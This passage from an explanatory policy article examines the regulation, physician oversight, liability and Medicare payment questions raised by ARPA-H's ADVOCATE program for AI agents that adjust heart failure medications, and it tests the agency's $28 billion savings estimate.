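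*This bill could make it legal for AI to prescribe medicine* (Office of Representative Schweikert, 2025), an article on the bill sponsor's own website, includes doubts from experts. One expert, Parikh, noted that AI devices face lower regulatory standards than drugs. That is a fair objection to treating FDA authorization as proof of competence, especially if the agency authorizes the first heart failure agent before the randomized trials have results.

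PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, a status last confirmed in July 2026. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely in the time left.

### State exceptions and bills

States have been more active, though mostly on other uses of AI. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). Many of the new laws concern chatbots, insurers' decisions and mental health. Colorado and Maine, for example, bar licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions (Manatt Health, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*, 2026). Those laws don't cover heart failure,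 but they show that some legislatures want a human to make clinical decisions.

Idaho and Iowa considered the most direct route to an AI license. Their bills, based on a model from a think tank called the Cicero Institute, would have created a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to issue licenses in tiers, depending on how autonomous an AI was and what it did. Companies could have started with a two-year provisional license under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills, as Manatt Health had expected.

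Utah instead grants temporary exceptions. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. But Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic renewal a month later.

Texas has had a similar program since January 2026, but Manatt Health found no public reports of anyone using it. Connecticut must produce a plan for one by January 2028, including an assessment of whether states could recognize one another's approvals. Such recognition would help ADVOCATE, whose agents have to work across the country.

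Utah's dispute also shows that agencies within a state may disagree. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the medical licensing board argued it was best positioned to make these assessments and complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. A developer could win over a state's AI office and still face opposition from the board that disciplines the doctors who use the agent.

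Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that hospitals should expect a patchwork of state rules for the next one to two years. He also warned that companies may decide small states are "not worth it". Many counties without a cardiologist are in thinly populated states, so the patients ARPA-H most wants to reach could be among the last to get an agent.

### Should a physician approve each dose?

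Physicians who object to autonomy may still see a use for AI. John Whyte of the American Medical Association (AMA), who warned about heart care without clear physician oversight, also told Fierce Healthcare that AI can help physicians reach more patients. But a physician can examine Ruth and notice that she looks unwell, which she may not mention on the phone. A medical board can also suspend a dangerous doctor, whose errors affect only that doctor's patients, while a faulty agent could repeat an error with thousands of people before anyone noticed.

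A physician quoted in *Physicians react to White House AI push* (Becker's Physician Leadership) sees a viable path for AI refills but hesitates over the heart failure drug sacubitril–valsartan, which is on Doctronic's list. Many patients can't tolerate it, and raising the dose is riskier than renewing the prescription.

ARPA-H argues that many patients have no physician adjusting their drugs. Warraich said in the agency's September announcement that the barrier is often "access to a clinician who can guide the care". For those patients, the agent should be compared with another year on the same low dose, which is what most patients in the CHAMP-HF registry got. Requiring a clinician to sign off on every step would also bring back the bottleneck ARPA-H wants to remove.

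ARPA-H and the AMA are closer in their positions than they sound. ARPA-H wants a clinician to prescribe the agent, and it expects health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. The AMA's demand for clear oversight doesn't have to mean approving every dose. They differ on whether limits that a physician sets in advance count as oversight. Kaiser Permanente could gather evidence on this by randomly assigning low-risk dose changes to approval beforehand or review afterward, then comparing errors and delays.

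The American Heart Association supports ADVOCATE but does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists or other health professionals, a spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare. The association is Duke's main partner in the program, so its support is not independent. ARPA-H similarly calls the agent a "clinician-extender". But in a county without a cardiologist, an agent that adjusted four drugs by itself would be doing a cardiologist's work.

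Penn LDI describes a proposal to license AI much as states license doctors. The AI would pass the medical licensing exams, then work under supervision until it had treated a set number of patients adequately. Its license would cover a defined scope and need renewal every year or two. In the institute's example, the AI could take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, so ADVOCATE's agent would need a broader license. The supervised period is more useful than the exams, because the Oxford study found that a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well people fared when they used it.

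### Who would be liable for a wrong dose

Suppose the agent raises Ruth's spironolactone when her potassium is already too high, and she ends up in the hospital. KevinMD's *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a physician's critique of ADVOCATE, asks whether the blame would fall on the programmer, ARPA-H, the health system or the clinician who has to face the family. ARPA-H is the least likely target, because federal law shields most policy decisions by government agencies from lawsuits. For the others, much would depend on what went wrong:

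| What went wrong | Most obvious defendant | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| A rule contained the wrong potassium limit | The agent's developer | The health system reviewed the rules |
| The hospital's software failed to pass on the latest blood test | The health system | The agent should have noticed that the result was missing |
| A clinician dismissed a correct alert | The clinician and the clinician's employer | Most alerts were false |
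| A clinician enrolled Ruth although she couldn't get regular blood tests | The clinician | The agent should have refused to raise the dose without one |

Ruth could sue several of them at once, and each would have a reason to blame the others. She would need the agent's records to find out what happened. The log that ARPA-H requires from the supervisory agent would help, as would the reasons that Atman's engine stores with each recommendation.

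A claim against the developer would probably allege a defective product, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Liability also depends on how the FDA authorizes the device. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval protects a device's maker from many claims under state law, but in 1996 it had refused similar protection for a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Few courts have ruled on whether De Novo devices get this protection. De Novo authorization, which Atman plans to request, may be easier to get than premarket approval but may leave the company more exposed to lawsuits.

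The health system has its own liability risk, because ARPA-H lets it control which actions the agent may take. A hospital that let the agent increase doses of drugs that raise potassium without recent blood tests would have trouble blaming the software for any resulting harm. It would also have to show that enough staff were available to answer alerts.

The clinician is in the most difficult legal position. If a doctor signs each dose change, ordinary malpractice law applies, and the doctor is liable for approving one carelessly. If the doctor only prescribed the agent, a court would probably ask whether the patient was suitable for it and whether the doctor responded to warnings. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) gives the example of a sepsis algorithm that recommends fluids that would kill a patient with kidney failure. Users can learn the blind spots of a fixed system, but an agent that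 keeps changing may develop new ones. ARPA-H wants agents to be updated remotely, so a doctor could be sued over a version released after they prescribed the agent.

State legislators introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, but none had passed when Manatt Health published its survey. One would extend malpractice law to excessive reliance on AI, and another would prevent developers from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. A draft federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers and the organizations that use their systems share liability for foreseeable harm.

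The fairest arrangement would make developers responsible for decisions their agents make without approval. The AMA has held since 2019 that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance, and the company behind the eye-screening system IDx-DR has done so. But insurance for a heart failure agent could be expensive. If one patient in 2,000 received compensation each year, and the average payment was $400,000, the cost would be $200 a year for each patient using the agent.

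### How anyone would pay for the agent

Medicare is the most important payer because most people with heart failure are over 65. It generally pays only for categories of services and practitioners that Congress has written into law, and there is no separate category for software that manages a disease. The Healthy Technology Act would change drug law but not Medicare law, so even an AI licensed to prescribe couldn't bill Medicare.

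Penultimate's *Who is responsible when the software acts* notes that Medicare pays for some autonomous AI services. The best known is the reading of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A fee per test works for a photograph, but a heart failure agent might talk with a patient 50 times a year, and a fee per conversation would reward unnecessary calls.

Medicare's monthly payments for managing chronic disease fit the work better, but they depend largely on how much time clinical staff spend, often at least 20 minutes a month. If an agent did that work, the hospital would have fewer minutes to bill. It could also lose income from the admissions the agent prevented. Kaiser Permanente insures its own patients and would keep the savings, so an agent that saves Kaiser money could still lose money for a hospital that is paid for each service.

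Under Medicare's ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), an organization could use an AI agent without having to count staff minutes. The model is a voluntary ten-year experiment that began in July 2026. Participating organizations use technology to manage chronic conditions and receive a fixed amount per patient, but they get the full amount only if enough patients meet health targets, such as controlled blood pressure. The FDA designed its TEMPO pilot to work alongside the model.

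In its original form, ACCESS is a poor fit for ADVOCATE. The conditions it covers include high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and narrowed arteries, but not heart failure. Many heart failure patients would qualify through another condition, but the organization would then be paid for improving that condition rather than their heart failure. The payments are also only a few hundred dollars per patient per year, which would have to cover the agent, the supervisor, insurance and the clinicians who answer alerts.

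Medicare could add heart failure, but it would need a suitable target. Paying for full doses would create an incentive to raise doses in patients who can't tolerate them. Paying for fewer admissions would be closer to what patients want, but many of the results would be due to chance. A clinic with 500 patients, 15% of whom are normally admitted in a year, would expect 75 admissions, but chance could easily produce anything from about 59 to 91. An agent that prevented one in five admissions would lower the expected number to 60, which a clinic could also reach by chance without the agent.

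### What the trials will record about costs

Warraich told Fierce Healthcare, "I don't make any payment models." But ARPA-H wants the final trials to record costs and the use of medical services, to help Medicare and other insurers decide how to pay for agents. The health systems will also measure how much time the agent saves clinicians and whether patients take their drugs more reliably. ARPA-H sought testers with different business models and types of insurance, which should make the results useful to more hospitals.

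The solicitation doesn't list which costs to count. A fair comparison would include the agent's price, supervision, extra blood tests, drugs and the time spent on alerts. Leaving out the time spent on alerts would be a serious mistake, because false alarms could use up much of the time the agent saves.

Even complete data may not show whether the agent saves money, because most patients cost little in a given year and a few cost a great deal. If the standard deviation of annual costs is $40,000, a plausible guess, a trial with 1,250 patients per group would estimate the difference in average cost to within about $3,100. It could barely distinguish a saving of $3,600 per patient from no saving. The ADVOCATE trials will also follow most patients for less than a year.

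### The $28 billion estimate

In January, ARPA-H said that ADVOCATE's success would save $55 billion a year in healthcare costs by reducing chronic cardiovascular disease. In September, it gave a figure of $28 billion a year for heart failure alone. The agency does not appear to have published a method for either estimate. Dividing $28 billion by the 7.7 million Americans with heart failure gives about $3,600 per person per year. If only half of them used an agent, it would have to save about $7,300 per user per year to reach the same total.

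The estimate doesn't look absurd compared with total spending. A 2020 review of US studies by Urbich and colleagues found median medical costs of about $24,400 a year per heart failure patient, so $3,600 would be a 15% cut. ARPA-H puts the yearly healthcare cost of cardiovascular disease at $393 billion, and the January figure is 14% of that. The percentages may be similar by coincidence, or because the estimate was calculated as a fixed share of total spending.

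The estimate looks much less plausible when built up from admissions. US hospitals admit people for heart failure roughly 1.2 million times a year. At an assumed $15,000 per stay, those admissions cost $18 billion in total:

| Heart failure admissions prevented | Savings per year | Savings per patient |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $1.8 billion | $230 |
| One in five | $3.6 billion | $470 |
| One in three | $6 billion | $780 |
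| All of them | $18 billion | $2,340 |

Preventing one in three would roughly match the result of the STRONG-HF trial, whose patients had just left the hospital and saw doctors repeatedly. An agent that did as well for every American with heart failure would save less than a quarter of ARPA-H's figure.

The rest would have to come from other savings. People with heart failure often enter the hospital for other reasons, but large savings there seem unlikely, since the difference between the groups in STRONG-HF was no bigger when the researchers counted readmissions for any cause. An agent could replace some clinic visits, though these cost far less than hospital stays. ARPA-H may also have included lost productivity in the September figure, which it describes only as "cost savings".

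The table also leaves out the cost of the agent. If an agent prevented one in five admissions and cost $300 per patient per year, the saving would fall from $470 to $170, and extra blood tests and drugs could use up the rest. Insurers might still pay for it, as they do for many treatments that improve health without saving money. The program could also recoup its budget with far smaller savings than ARPA-H advertises. A net saving of $20 per patient across all 7.7 million patients would come to $154 million a year, more than twice what ADVOCATE costs.
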